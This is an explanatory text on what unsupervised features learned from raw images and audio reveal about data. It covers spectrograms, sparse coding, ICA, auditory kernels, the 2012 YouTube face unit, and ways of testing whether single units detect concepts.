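# What features learned from raw images and audio reveal about the data

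## From pixels and sound waves to learned features

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, which are set by training on example data. Many networks train on examples that people have labelled, such as photographs marked "dog" or "truck" and recordings paired with a transcript. Others train on the photographs or recordings alone. Even inside these networks, researchers often find quantities that rise when the input contains an edge at a certain angle, the sound of an "s" or a particular kind of voice. The best-known example is a face detector that emerged in a network trained on unlabelled video frames.

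Whether such a network has learned what a face is depends on what numbers it receives, what it computes from them, and how broadly we define "learned."

### Images and sound as numbers

A greyscale photograph is a table of whole numbers, one for each pixel. In the common 8-bit format, 0 stands for black and 255 for white, as Athitsos explains in *Images and Convolutions*. A colour photograph needs three such tables, for red, green and blue, so an 800 by 600 pixel picture contains 1.44 million numbers. Li, Johnson and Yeung (2017) use the term "semantic gap" for the difference between these numbers and what a person sees in the picture, such as a cat. None of the numbers identifies which pixels belong to the cat, and a large share of them change if the cat moves slightly or the lighting changes, even though the cat is the same.

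Sound reaches a microphone as rapid changes in air pressure. A recorder measures the pressure at regular intervals and rounds each measurement to a whole number, typically between −32,768 and 32,767. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Phonetics and Speech Feature Extraction*, give 16,000 measurements a second as a common rate for microphone speech. At that rate, a three-second sentence becomes a list of 48,000 numbers, called the waveform. Capturing a wave takes at least two measurements per cycle, so a rate of 16,000 covers frequencies up to 8,000 hertz (cycles per second).

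With practice, a person can find the vowels in a waveform, because their pattern repeats regularly, and can tell them from the irregular hiss of an "s" or "sh". Most speech systems, however, work from the frequencies in the sound. Any complex wave is a sum of sine waves of different frequencies, and a spectrogram shows how strong each frequency is at each moment.

To make one, a program cuts the waveform into short overlapping windows, brief enough that the sound hardly changes within each. Lee, Largman and colleagues (2009), in *Unsupervised feature learning for audio classification using convolutional deep belief networks*, used windows of 20 milliseconds, each starting 10 milliseconds after the last. At 16,000 measurements a second, one window holds 320 of them. The program then applies the discrete Fourier transform to each window:

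X[k] = Σ x[n] · e^(−2πikn/N), summed over n = 0, 1, …, N − 1

Here x[n] is the nth measurement in the window, N is the number of measurements (320), and i is the square root of −1. X[k] is a complex number whose size gives the strength of the wave that completes k cycles within the window. The window lasts 20 milliseconds, so k = 1 stands for 50 hertz, k = 2 for 100 hertz, and so on up to 8,000 hertz, which makes about 160 frequency channels. Each window becomes one column of the picture, with low frequencies at the bottom, and the columns are side by side in order of time.

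A spectrogram of one second of speech with roughly 100 columns of 160 values contains about 16,000 numbers, as many as the original waveform. It drops the timing of each wave within its cycle and arranges the remaining information so that patterns spread over hundreds of measurements become visible shapes.

Many systems compress raw audio into a log-mel spectrogram. Human hearing separates low frequencies better than high ones, and engineers imitate this with the mel scale, mel(f) = 1127 ln(1 + f/700), on which equal steps sound equally far apart. The step from 100 to 200 hertz covers about 133 mels, while the step from 4,000 to 4,100 hertz covers about 24. To make the spectrogram, engineers pool the sound's energy into bands of equal width in mels and take logarithms. The classifiers in *CNN Architectures for Large-Scale Audio Classification* (2016) take in 960 milliseconds of sound at a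 time as a log-mel grid of 96 time steps by 64 bands, much as an image network takes in a small greyscale picture.

### A summary designed by hand

Before neural networks learned features from audio, engineers chose which properties of speech to keep. Their standard summary, the mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs), is based on how the body produces a voice. Air from the lungs makes the vocal folds vibrate at a rate called the fundamental frequency, which listeners hear as pitch. The vibration also produces harmonics at whole-number multiples of that rate, so folds vibrating at 115 hertz also produce waves at 230, 345, 460 hertz and so on. The throat, mouth and nose then amplify some of these waves and damp others. The amplified frequency regions, called formants, shift as the tongue and lips move. In Jurafsky and Martin's example spectra, the first two formants are at 268 and 2,416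 hertz for the vowel of "tea" and at 295 and 817 hertz for the vowel of "moo", so nearly all the difference between them is in the second formant.

A vowel's spectrum thus combines a fine ripple from the harmonics with a few broad hills from the shape of the vocal tract. To separate them, the MFCC procedure treats the logarithm of the spectrum as a wave and splits it into slow components, which describe the hills, and fast components, which describe the ripple. It keeps the first 12 coefficients, which are all slow, and adds one number for overall energy. It then adds the rate of change of each of these 13 numbers and the rate of change of that rate, for a total of 39 numbers per window.

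MFCCs discard most information about pitch. The engineers wanted to recognise phones (single speech sounds, such as the "s" in "sun"), and in English pitch does little to distinguish one phone from another. A network that receives only MFCCs therefore has very little pitch information to learn from, however long it trains.

SpeechBrain's *Speech Features* describes a trend in deep learning towards giving networks simple inputs and letting them learn higher-level descriptions themselves. People still choose the window length and frequency bands for these inputs. Even a raw waveform depends on a chosen sampling rate, and it can't represent frequencies above half that rate.

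### Units, layers and directions

The basic element of a network is the unit, also known as a neuron. Torralba, Isola and Freeman, in *Neural Networks*, describe it as a weighted sum followed by a simple function:

h = g(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

The x's are the inputs, the w's are weights, b is a constant called the bias, and g is an activation function, such as one that replaces negative results with zero. A unit with positive weights on one column of pixels and negative weights on the next gives a high value when the first column is bright and the second is dark. Many units that take the same inputs form a layer. The next layer takes their outputs as its inputs, so its units can respond to combinations of the patterns that earlier units respond to.

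The weights and biases are parameters. Training sets them, and afterwards they stay the same for every input. The values that the units take on are activations, which change with every new picture or sound. The list of activations that a layer computes for one input is that layer's representation of the input. Some textbooks define the term more narrowly. MIT's *Representation Learning*, for example, defines a representation as a mapping from raw data to something more compact and structured. A layer's list of activations can be longer than the input and have no apparent structure.

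One cause of the jumble is that information can be spread over several units. Suppose that, on suitable scales, one unit's activation equals a voice's pitch plus its loudness, and another's equals pitch minus loudness. Neither unit alone tracks pitch, but half of the first plus half of the second equals it exactly. Such a weighted combination is called a direction, because a layer with N units defines a space of N dimensions and the weights define a line through it. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) writes this as f_u(x) = f(x) · u, where f(x) is the representation of input x and u is the list of weights. A single unit is the special case in which one weight is 1 and the rest are 0. Hand-designed summaries can spread information in the same way. Aalto University's *Cepstrum and MFCC* notes that the positions of the formants are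 hard to read from the coefficients because the information is distributed over several of them.

### Training without labels

Training begins with parameters set more or less at random and a loss, a formula that scores how badly the network does on an example. An optimiser changes the parameters in small steps to lower the average loss over the training data. When the data is labelled, the loss compares the network's answer with the one a person gave. Lecturers at MIT (2024) point out that labels are expensive and limiting.

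Unsupervised learning is training without human labels, so the loss has to be computed from the data alone. An autoencoder, for example, is a network trained to reproduce its own input after passing it through a restricted middle layer, and its loss can be the squared difference between the original pixels and the reproduced ones. Training is usually called self-supervised when the data are used to create a prediction task. A program might hide part of a photograph or recording and have the network predict the missing part. Nobody has to label the correct answer, because the program already has the original.

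No term in such a loss refers to faces or voices. If a unit learns to track either, it does so because this helped lower the error, or as a by-product of something else that did.

### Feature, concept and factor

Researchers use the word "feature" for several different things. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists individual neurons, directions and components of circuits (subnetworks that account for some behaviour) among its current meanings. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) offers three working definitions, none with full confidence: any function of the input, a property of the input that people can interpret, or a property to which a large enough network will reliably dedicate a neuron. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) set a stricter test, requiring that a feature both predict a concept and be causally relevant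 to it, so that turning the feature up or down changes the network's behaviour.

Adopting the strict definition would decide by wording a question that experiments should answer. Much of the evidence about image and audio networks concerns units whose activations nobody has ever raised or lowered. A broad definition leaves the question open: a feature is any unit, direction or other quantity computed in a network that responds to some pattern in the input.

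A concept is a category or property that people have a word for, such as "face" or "female voice". Barez and colleagues also allow concepts without names, and networks may well make distinctions that no language has words for. But to check whether a feature matches a concept, someone has to sort inputs by whether they fit the concept, which is hard to do without a word for it. A factor is something in the world, rather than in the network or the language, that varies and helps to produce the data, such as the lighting in a room, the pose of a head or the person who is speaking.

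If a unit fires for high-pitched voices, the feature is the unit's response. Somebody might attach the concept "female" to it. The factor might be the speaker's vocal anatomy, since longer and heavier vocal folds vibrate more slowly. In a large set of recordings of adults, the three will mostly vary together, so it would be easy to write "the network has a female-voice unit" without distinguishing them.

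The unit responds to pitch, which depends only partly on anatomy, so outside that set its activity doesn't reliably match the word. A young child's voice activates it whether the child is a girl or a boy. A woman with a deep voice doesn't activate it, even though the word applies to her. A man activates it when he switches to falsetto, although his vocal folds are the same. In English, an ordinary speaker's pitch also rises at the end of a yes-or-no question.

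The input format also affects which patterns are visible. Lee and colleagues observed that women's vowels show finer horizontal banding at the bottom of the spectrogram, while men's look more blurred. The window length probably explains much of this contrast. A 20-millisecond window spreads each harmonic over roughly 100 to 200 hertz. At a pitch of 234 hertz, as in a woman's vowel from one of Jurafsky and Martin's examples, the harmonics are far enough apart to show as separate stripes, but at 115 hertz they run together. A longer window would show separate stripes for the lower voice too, with no change in the speakers or in the meaning of "female".

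### Five claims in one sentence

"The network has learned X" can make any of five claims.

1. A feature is selective for X, meaning that it responds more strongly to inputs with X than to inputs without it.
2. X can be decoded, meaning that a probe (a small model trained to predict X from the representation) does better than always guessing the commonest answer.
3. X accounts for much of the representation, meaning that a large share of the variation in the activations goes with X.
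4. The network uses X, meaning that altering the activations that carry X changes what the network goes on to compute.
5. X is a real factor behind the data, meaning that something in the world varies in the way X describes and helped to produce the images or sounds.

None of these implies the next. Suppose one recording in a hundred contains a whistle, and a unit responds twice as strongly to whistles on average, but with a wide scatter. The unit is selective, but a probe may fail to beat always answering "no whistle", which is right 99 per cent of the time. Decoding can also succeed using only a small part of the representation. Three units in a layer of a thousand could encode a speaker's pitch exactly while the other 997 vary with something else. Barez and colleagues caution that researchers should consider carefully what they can conclude from the mere presence of information in a network.

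A property can also cause most of the variation in a layer's activations but have no effect on later layers. For example, the next layer might cancel out variation due to loudness. A network may also depend on a distinction that matches no factor in the world. It could group vowel recordings by whether their spectrograms look striped or blurred, and altering the activations that carry this distinction could change every grouping. But the boundary between striped and blurred depends on an engineer's choice of a 20-millisecond window.

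## Why simple objectives produce edge detectors and sound filters

Researchers understand the origin of edge detectors better than that of any other learned feature. Many unsupervised methods trained on small pieces of ordinary photographs produce units that respond to a short boundary between light and dark at a specific position and angle. Some cells in the visual cortex of cats and monkeys respond to similar patterns. A cell's "receptive field" is the part of the image that affects it, together with the pattern of light and dark that excites it. In the 1990s, researchers looked for an objective that would produce these receptive fields without mentioning edges. One objective that works is to describe each image accurately with as few active features as possible.

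### The cost of describing an edge

Sparse coding rebuilds an image patch as a weighted sum of patterns from a learned dictionary. Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, trained such a dictionary by minimising a cost with two parts:

E = Σ [I(x, y) − Σ aᵢφᵢ(x, y)]² + λ Σ S(aᵢ/σ)

I(x, y) is the brightness of the pixel in column x and row y. Each pattern φᵢ in the dictionary is a small picture, and its coefficient aᵢ is the amount of that pattern in the patch. The first term adds up the squared difference between the patch and its reconstruction over all pixels. The second term adds up a penalty S, which grows with the size of a coefficient, over all coefficients. The constant σ sets the scale, and λ sets the weight of the penalty relative to the reconstruction error. Olshausen and Field tried three forms of S, including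 the absolute value |a| and log(1 + a²), and got similar dictionaries with each.

Consider a patch of 4 by 4 pixels whose left half is dark (−1 at every pixel) and right half is bright (+1). Let S be the absolute value, with σ = 1 and λ = 0.1. The squared pixel values of each dictionary pattern must add up to 1, because otherwise making the patterns stronger and the coefficients smaller would lower the penalty.

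One dictionary has 16 patterns, each with a single bright pixel. Rebuilding the patch exactly takes all 16, with coefficients of size 1, so the penalty is 0.1 × 16 = 1.6. Another dictionary includes an edge-shaped pattern, with −¼ throughout the left half and +¼ throughout the right. This one pattern rebuilds the patch exactly with a coefficient of 4, so the penalty is 0.1 × 4 = 0.4.

The edge pattern doesn't lower the objective value for every image, though. Suppose the second dictionary consists of 16 such patterns, each made of +¼ and −¼ and at right angles to the others as lists of numbers. For a patch that is blank except for one pixel of value 1, the objective value is 0.1 with the single-pixel dictionary. It is 0.4 with the second dictionary, which needs all 16 patterns, each with a coefficient of size ¼. In a collection containing only such specks and patches that match one of the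 16 patterns as the edge does, the second dictionary gives a lower average once the matching patches exceed a fifth of the total. So the better dictionary under this objective depends on the data.

Training alternates between two steps. First the program holds the dictionary fixed and finds the coefficients that minimise E for each patch. Then it changes each pattern slightly in the direction of the remaining error, in proportion to that pattern's coefficient. Patterns that were active thus move towards whatever the reconstruction missed. (Sparse autoencoders apply the same kind of objective to a network's activations instead of to pixels.)

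### Edges from photographs

Olshausen and Field trained 192 patterns, starting from random values, on patches of 16 by 16 pixels from ten photographs of natural scenes in the American Northwest. After about 400,000 presentations, the great majority of the patterns were small bars or edges, each with its own position, angle and coarseness.

The coefficients also became sparser. Their kurtosis, which is zero for a bell curve and high for a quantity that is usually near zero but occasionally very large, rose from 7 with the random starting patterns to 20 after training. Kurtosis was positive even with the random patterns because the penalty pushes coefficients towards zero whatever the patterns are. Sparsity alone is therefore weak evidence about the images, and the change in the patterns is better evidence.

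To check whether the method recovers structure that is really in the data, Olshausen and Field also trained it on artificial images built from known patterns. They used scattered single pixels, gratings (regular stripes), and small, localised groups of stripes, and in each case the method learned the patterns used to build the images.

Principal component analysis, an older method, finds patterns that spread over the whole patch of a photograph rather than edges. It looks for the patterns along which patches vary most, using only the covariance, which records how strongly each pair of pixels varies together. Olshausen and Field got patterns that looked the same from noise in which every frequency had the same strength as in a photograph but a random phase, meaning that the peaks of each wave were in random places. Bell and Sejnowski explain in *The "Independent Components" of Natural Scenes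 are Edge Filters* (1997) that an edge consists of many waves of different frequencies whose phases line up at the edge. The covariance contains the strengths of the waves but not their alignment, so a method based on covariance alone can't detect edges.

Bell and Sejnowski reached edges by another route, independent component analysis (ICA). It starts from the model

x = As

In the model x = As, x is the list of pixel values in a patch, s is a list of hidden causes, and each column of the matrix A is the pattern that one cause adds to the image. The program searches for a second matrix W, whose rows are filters that recover the causes as u = Wx. A filter is a list of weights for computing a response, while a dictionary pattern, or column of A, is what that response adds to the reconstruction, and the two can look different.

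The program chooses W to make the outputs in u as statistically independent as possible, so that knowing one helps as little as possible in predicting the others. Removing correlations between the outputs is a much weaker requirement, which many different matrices satisfy. If the model is right and the causes don't follow bell curves, independence determines the filters up to their order and scale. More general models lack this guarantee.

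The training set had 17,595 patches of 12 by 12 pixels from four photographs of trees, leaves and similar scenes. Most of the 144 resulting filters were localised and had a preferred angle. The average kurtosis of their outputs was 10.04, compared with 3.74 for principal components. Bell and Sejnowski repeated the training from several random starting points and got similar results.

### Filters for sound

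The same approach works on waveforms. In *Efficient coding of natural sounds*, Lewicki (2002) used ICA to learn filters for short stretches of sound and found that their form depended on the class of sound. Animal vocalisations gave long filters that resembled the sine waves of a Fourier transform, each tuned to a narrow band of frequencies. Environmental sounds gave filters more concentrated in time, especially at high frequencies. Filters learned from a mixture of the two classes came closest to the tuning of the auditory nerve.

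This method cuts sound into blocks of fixed length, so a click may fall across a boundary, and the same click at two points in a block may need two filters. Smith and Lewicki (2006), in *Efficient auditory coding*, used a model in which short waveforms, called kernels, can start at any moment:

x(t) = Σ s(m, i) · φₘ(t − τ(m, i)) + ε(t)

Here x(t) is the sound at time t, and φₘ is the mth kernel. The sum covers every use i of every kernel m, and each use has a strength s(m, i) and a starting time τ(m, i). The term ε(t) is the part of the sound that the kernels don't capture. To encode a sound, the program finds the kernel and starting time that best match the waveform, subtracts that kernel's contribution, and repeats the search on the remainder until no match exceeds a threshold. A few kernel uses can then represent a sound that would otherwise take hundreds of measurements.

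Smith and Lewicki trained 30 kernels on recorded sentences in *Learning efficient auditory codes using spikes predicts cochlear filters*, a 2004 forerunner of that work. Each kernel started as random noise and could grow or shrink during training. The kernels became waves that start abruptly and decay gradually. Physiologists had estimated the corresponding filters in cats by recording from single fibres of the auditory nerve. Twenty-five kernels had a correlation above 0.8 with a cat filter, and the other five had a correlation above 0.5. These figures are somewhat inflated because Smith and Lewicki picked the most similar cat filter for each kernel and aligned the two by hand.

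At 10,000 to 20,000 bits a second, the kernels also encoded speech with about twice the fidelity of a Fourier code. Above 60,000 bits a second the Fourier code was much better, perhaps because the kernels had adapted to the louder parts of the sound and not to its faintest details.

The 2006 study used three kinds of sound: mammalian vocalisations, brief noises such as cracking twigs, and background sounds such as rain. Zhang (2018) reports in *Efficient auditory coding*, a set of lecture slides on the study, that speech alone also gave kernels that match the cat filters, which suggests that speech has adapted to what mammalian ears encode well. But speech mixes steady vowels with abrupt consonants, so it may simply resemble the mixture of other natural sounds. Early analyses of this kind used only American English, as Stilp and Assgari (2015) note in *Languages across the world are efficiently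 coded by the auditory system*, which extends the ICA approach to other languages.

The kernels start abruptly and decay slowly, which reveals something about how the sounds arose. The encoding procedure works the same way forward and backward in time, so training on reversed recordings should give reversed kernels. The asymmetry must therefore come from the recordings. In a voice, for example, each pulse from the vocal folds sets off a vibration that then dies away.

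### From the filters back to the data

Changing the data changes the filters, as with the artificial images and the classes of sound, and this is the strongest support for treating filters as evidence about data. Saxe, Bhand and colleagues extended this to biology in *Unsupervised learning models of primary cortical receptive fields and receptive field plasticity*. They found that several unsupervised algorithms reproduce normal receptive fields for more than one of the senses, and also account for the altered receptive fields of animals in environments that experimenters had changed.

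*Emergence of unique hues from sparse coding of color in natural scenes* (2026) applies the idea to colour. It treats each colour as a list of three numbers and learns a sparse dictionary for the colours in natural scenes. Unique hues are the red, green, yellow and blue that people see as unmixed. As with edges, the sparse dictionary captures structure that the covariance of the data misses.

However, Olshausen and Field explicitly built in a preference for sparse codes. Bell and Sejnowski did so implicitly, because the S-shaped function in their algorithm amounts to an assumption that the causes are sparse. They point out that ICA without this assumption would find mostly sparse components, but also a few that are less sparse than a bell curve. The assumption is therefore reasonable for photographs, though it makes their algorithm miss those few components.

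Whether it is reasonable to assume sparse, independent filter responses for other images depends on their content. *Do Generalized-Gamma Scale Mixtures of Normals Fit Large Image Datasets?* (2025), which considers natural, medical and remote-sensing images, argues that sparse responses from edge-like filters are plausible when each region contains only a few prominent oriented structures. Independence is a reasonable assumption for edges that are far enough apart, but not for neighbouring edges, because a long contour activates a whole row of filters at once.

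Edge-like filters can also emerge from much simpler methods. *An Analysis of Single-Layer Networks in Unsupervised Feature Learning* (Coates, Lee and Ng, 2011) compared several methods on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, including k-means clustering, which assigns each patch to the nearest of K centres, moves each centre to the average of its patches, and repeats. The centres became sharply localised edge filters, much like those from a sparse autoencoder, but only after the images were whitened to remove correlations between pixels. Preprocessing had also affected Bell and Sejnowski's results. Their dictionary patterns spread across the whole patch until they switched to images that Olshausen had filtered, which gave small edges at several scales.

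Standard k-means represents each patch by a single centre, so it is an extreme form of sparse coding, with one active coefficient fixed at 1. Its results therefore don't show that edges can emerge without a sparsity assumption, and its agreement with the other methods is less surprising.

A better test is to remove the sparsity constraint. *Nonlinear dynamics of localization in neural receptive fields* (2025) analyses a network that learns without one and still develops localised receptive fields. The fields depend on the covariance of the data and on how the individual input values are distributed. They have a position but no preferred angle, so the result explains only part of what makes an edge detector.

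*On sources to variabilities of simple cells in the primary visual cortex* (2025) derives the shapes of edge filters without any training data. It uses a mathematical theory of how receptive fields should respond to geometric changes in an image, and presents this as compatible with sparse coding. If general facts about viewing a scene are enough to predict edge filters, then finding them in a network reveals little about whether it trained on photographs of forests or streets, since both would be likely to produce them.

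### Why untrained filters work

Researchers often judge features by how well a classifier can use them, but this can lead them to credit training for performance that comes from the network's design. In *On Random Weights and Unsupervised Feature Learning*, Saxe, Koh and colleagues (2011) tested networks with random filters, training only the final classifier. Each network slid its filters across the image, squared the responses, and summed them over small neighbourhoods.

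On a greyscale version of CIFAR-10, a classifier working directly on pixels reached 28.2 per cent accuracy, the best random network reached 53.2 per cent, and the best trained network reached 59.5 per cent. So about four-fifths of the improvement over pixels came without training any filters, and the training that produced the rest included a stage that used labels. On NORB, a set of photographs of toys, random filters reached 95.2 per cent, compared with 97.2 per cent for the k-means features of Coates and colleagues.

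Saxe and colleagues explain this with a theorem. If the filter wraps around at the image's borders, the summed squared response is proportional to

Σ |F(k)|² |X(k)|²

where |F(k)| is the strength of frequency k in the filter, |X(k)| is its strength in the image, and the sum runs over all frequencies. For an image with a fixed total energy, the sum is largest when all the energy is at the frequency where the filter is strongest. The best input is therefore a pattern of regular stripes, even if the filter is random. Shifting the stripes sideways makes no difference, because their phase doesn't appear in the formula. Without the wrap-around, stripes are still nearly the best input.

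An untrained unit can thus be selective for stripes at one angle and tolerate shifts in their position. Neither these properties nor good classification shows that the unit has learned anything from photographs. The weights are better evidence, because random filters look like noise while trained ones look like edges, and that difference must come from the training.

### What these filters leave out

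No single filter corresponds to an object. A patch of 16 by 16 pixels covers about a thousandth of each photograph Olshausen and Field used, and an upright edge in it could belong to a tree trunk, a door frame or someone's cheek. Similarly, the sound kernels are far too short to contain a word, even after some grew longer in training. They began at 100 measurements, or about 6 milliseconds at 16,000 measurements a second. They describe how a sound begins and rings, but the same few kernels are used for many words and speakers.

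The filters preserve information about objects that a classifier can extract. With 4,000 k-means features, Coates and colleagues reached 79.6 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10, against 37.3 per cent for an earlier classifier that used raw pixels. On STL-10, which has only 100 labelled examples per class, 1,600 features gave 51.5 per cent. The classifier still needed labels to learn which combinations of edges go with which class, but the unsupervised filters made the classes easier to learn.

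Bell and Sejnowski describe edges as the first level of invariance in images, because linear filters can detect them. But objects shift, rotate, change size and appear in different light, and a weighted sum of pixels can't stay constant through all of that while still distinguishing one object from another. Adding more linear filters wouldn't remove this limitation. Pooling gives some tolerance to small shifts, as the random networks show, but recognising a face wherever it appears takes further stages that combine edges into larger shapes. Coates, Karpathy and Ng, in *Emergence of Object-Selective Features in Unsupervised Feature Learning*, built such stages by combining k-means with a second clustering method that groups similar features. Some features became sensitive to human faces, and the system could combine these into detectors that tolerated large changes in position and size.

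## A face detector learned without labels

In *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning* (2012), Le, Ranzato and colleagues trained a much larger network on unlabelled frames from 10 million YouTube videos. They then searched it for a single unit that could tell faces from other things.

They claim that this unit is selective for faces. To measure selectivity, researchers often choose a threshold and classify an image as a face if the unit's response exceeds it. The hit rate is the share of faces classified as faces, and the false-alarm rate is the share of other images classified as faces. A detector needs both a high hit rate and a low false-alarm rate, since a unit that fires for every image would have a perfect hit rate. Pohl et al. (2026) likewise treat sensitivity and specificity as separate dimensions of how the brain represents things such as faces, along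 with invariance and whether the information is available for later processing.

### The network and its loss

Le and colleagues took one colour frame of 200 by 200 pixels from each video. They ran a standard face-detection program on 100,000 random patches of 60 by 60 pixels from these frames, and it detected faces in fewer than 3 per cent. Nobody sorted the frames by content. Choosing images by content can partly substitute for labelling them. Liao, Leibo and Poggio (2018), in *Unsupervised learning of clutter-resistant visual representations from natural videos*, also used unlabelled videos to learn about faces, but they chose videos of faces and supplied closely cropped faces as templates.

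The network is an autoencoder with three stages of three layers each. The first layer of each stage applies filters that each cover a small region of the input. The second layer pools neighbouring filters by taking the square root of the sum of their squared outputs. The third layer evens out contrast by subtracting the local average and dividing by the local strength of the signal. The network could learn different filters for each position, whereas many image networks use the same filters at every position. It had 1 billion weights, and training took three days on 1,000 machines.

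Each stage has a loss with two terms, and training minimised the sum over the three stages:

Σᵢ [ ‖W₂W₁ᵀxᵢ − xᵢ‖² + λ Σⱼ √(ε + Hⱼ(W₁ᵀxᵢ)²) ]

Here xᵢ is the stage's input for the ith example, W₁ holds the filters, and W₂ holds the weights that rebuild the input from the filter outputs. Hⱼ picks out the filters in the jth pool, ε is a small constant, and λ is 0.1. As in sparse coding, the two terms are a reconstruction error and a penalty on activity, but the penalty applies to pools of filters instead of single filters.

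If two filters output 3 and 4 for the same picture, the penalty (ignoring ε and λ) is 3 + 4 = 7 when they belong to different pools and √(9 + 16) = 5 when they share one. Training therefore favours pools of filters that tend to be active together, such as filters for the same edge at slightly different positions. When the edge moves and the outputs change from 5 and 0 to 0 and 5, the pooled value stays at 5. Repeating this over three stages can produce units that tolerate larger changes.

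### The search for a face unit

The units in the trained network are unlabelled, so Le and colleagues used labelled images to find the one that detects faces. Their test set had 37,000 images, of which 13,026 were faces from Labeled Faces in the Wild, a public collection of face photographs, and the rest were random pictures from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. For each unit, they tried 20 evenly spaced thresholds between its lowest and highest activation and kept the threshold with the best accuracy. They did the same for human bodies and cat faces, with test sets in the same proportions.

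| Percentage of test images classified correctly | Faces | Bodies | Cats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answering "no" | 64.8 | 64.8 | 64.8 |
| Best unit in the untrained network | 67.0 | 66.5 | 66.0 |
| Best unit in the first layer | 71.0 | 67.2 | 67.1 |
| Best linear filter | 74.0 | 68.1 | 67.8 |
| K-means clustering | 72.5 | 69.3 | 68.5 |
| Ordinary deep autoencoder, three layers | 72.3 | 71.2 | 67.5 |
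| Best unit without contrast normalisation | 78.5 | 71.8 | 69.3 |
| Best unit in the full network | 81.7 | 76.7 | 74.8 |

The linear filters in the table are 100,000 patches from the training images. Each one scores a test image by how closely the two match, pixel by pixel. For faces, the best filter achieves more than half of the face unit's gain in accuracy over always answering "no", probably because photographs of faces have similar layouts. For bodies and cats, the best filter achieves less than a third of the corresponding unit's gain. Accuracy is lowest for cats, but a simple template explains less of it than it does for faces.

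Le and colleagues picked the best unit and its threshold on the same images they used to report its accuracy, which inflates the result. The same search through the untrained network found nothing better than 67.0 per cent. That comparison only partly controls for the inflation, because trained units may differ more from one another and so give the search more to choose from. Still, luck can't account for much of the gap. With 37,000 images, a single unit's accuracy varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 0.2 percentage points, while the face unit beats the best of 100,000 linear filters by 7.7 points.

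A more serious problem is that the faces and the other pictures came from different collections, so a unit could score well by responding to some other difference between them, such as how photographers framed the subject. To test whether faces in the training data mattered, Le and colleagues removed every frame in which the face-detection program found a face and retrained the network. The best unit then scored only 72.5 per cent, less than the best linear filter. Since the test images were the same, most of the original unit's advantage must depend on the removed frames. Those frames also contained hair, necks and shoulders, so the result doesn't show that the unit responds to facial features alone.

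The unit tolerated shifts, changes of size and turns of the head, although each test used only ten faces. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) trained a car classifier on the features in the same network's last layer. They then altered pictures of cars so slightly that a person would hardly notice, but the classifier no longer recognised them.

Le and colleagues also trained the network to sort ImageNet photographs into about 22,000 categories, this time using labels to adjust all its weights. It reached 15.8 per cent accuracy, while the best earlier result was 9.3 per cent. The same network without unsupervised training reached 13.6 per cent, so about two-thirds of the gain came from other factors, such as the network's design and size. On an older version of ImageNet with about 10,000 categories, the network scored 19.2 per cent with unsupervised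 training and 16.1 per cent without it, compared with an earlier record of 16.7 per cent. In both cases the unsupervised stage had used ImageNet pictures as well as video frames, and the scores depend on the whole network, so they are weak evidence about the face unit.

### Detecting something rare

Faces made up 35 per cent of the test images, but they are much rarer in most collections of pictures. If a share p of the inputs are faces, the share of detections that really are faces is

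hp / (hp + f(1 − p))

where h is the hit rate and f is the false-alarm rate. An accuracy of 81.7 per cent is compatible with many pairs of h and f. Assume for simplicity that the unit gets 81.7 per cent of faces right and 81.7 per cent of other images right, so that f is 18.3 per cent.

If 3 per cent of 10,000 images are faces, the unit would fire for about 245 of the 300 faces and about 1,775 of the 9,700 other images, so only about 12 per cent of its detections would be faces. At the same detection and false-alarm rates, about 71 per cent of its detections in the original test set would be correct. Always answering "no" for the 10,000 images would be 97 per cent accurate, far better than the unit at this threshold. A higher threshold would cut the false alarms but miss more faces.

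Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, found a real case of this in AlexNet, an image classifier trained with labels. They recorded its units' responses to 721,536 photographs, of which 1,241 showed monarch butterflies. One unit looks like a monarch detector by two measures. Of its 60 strongest responses, 59 were to monarchs, and its average response to monarchs was about 24 times its average response to everything else.

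But those 59 photographs are only 5 per cent of the monarchs, and another 72 monarchs produced no response. Gale and colleagues then looked for the threshold that maximises the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate. At that threshold, about 99 per cent of the images that activated the unit showed something other than a monarch. The unit does respond more to monarchs than to other images, probably because of some pattern that is common on them, but neither threshold makes it a usable detector.

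### What the strongest examples show

To see what the face unit represented, Le and colleagues looked at the 48 test images that activated it most and computed an artificial image that would activate it as strongly as possible. Both supported the interpretation that the unit represented faces. However, 48 images are about 0.1 per cent of the test set, and the monarch unit shows that the images that activate a unit most can reveal little about how it responds to the rest.

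People may also see a theme in the images that most activate a unit even when the unit is not special. Szegedy and colleagues compared single units with random directions, in a network trained on handwritten digits and in AlexNet, by collecting the images with the highest values for each. The top images for one digit unit shared a round lower stroke, for example, and those for one random direction shared a loop at the lower left. The random directions looked as meaningful as the units, which suggests that a shared theme among a unit's top images is not evidence that training assigned the theme to that unit.

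Szegedy and colleagues judged the images by eye. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced this judgement with a score. They used a collection of pictures in which people had marked, pixel by pixel, where each of more than a thousand concepts appears. For every unit, they marked the places where its activation was in the top 0.5 per cent and compared these with the places people had marked:

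IoU = (area in both the unit's regions and the concept's regions) / (area in either)

The score is 1 if the regions coincide and 0 if they never overlap. Bau and colleagues called a unit a detector for its best-matching concept if the score exceeded 0.04. This threshold is low, since a unit can exceed it when the two regions have equal areas and less than 8 per cent of the unit's region lies on the concept.

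They then tested whether individual units match concepts better than other directions do. In an AlexNet trained to classify scenes, they applied a random rotation to a layer of 256 units, replacing each unit with a weighted combination of all of them. A rotation loses no information, because the next layer can reverse it and compute the same result, but the number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80 per cent. Smaller rotations caused smaller drops. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), a longer account of the method, reports significant drops in two further networks, one trained on scenes and one on objects.

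The two results are compatible. Similar pictures tend to have similar representations, so they tend to have similar values along any direction. The images with the highest values along a random direction therefore often resemble one another, and a viewer can usually name something they share. Matching the outline of a lamp or a dog across thousands of pictures is a much harder test. The rotation test is better evidence because it compares units and directions by the same fixed rule, but it can only find concepts on the list.

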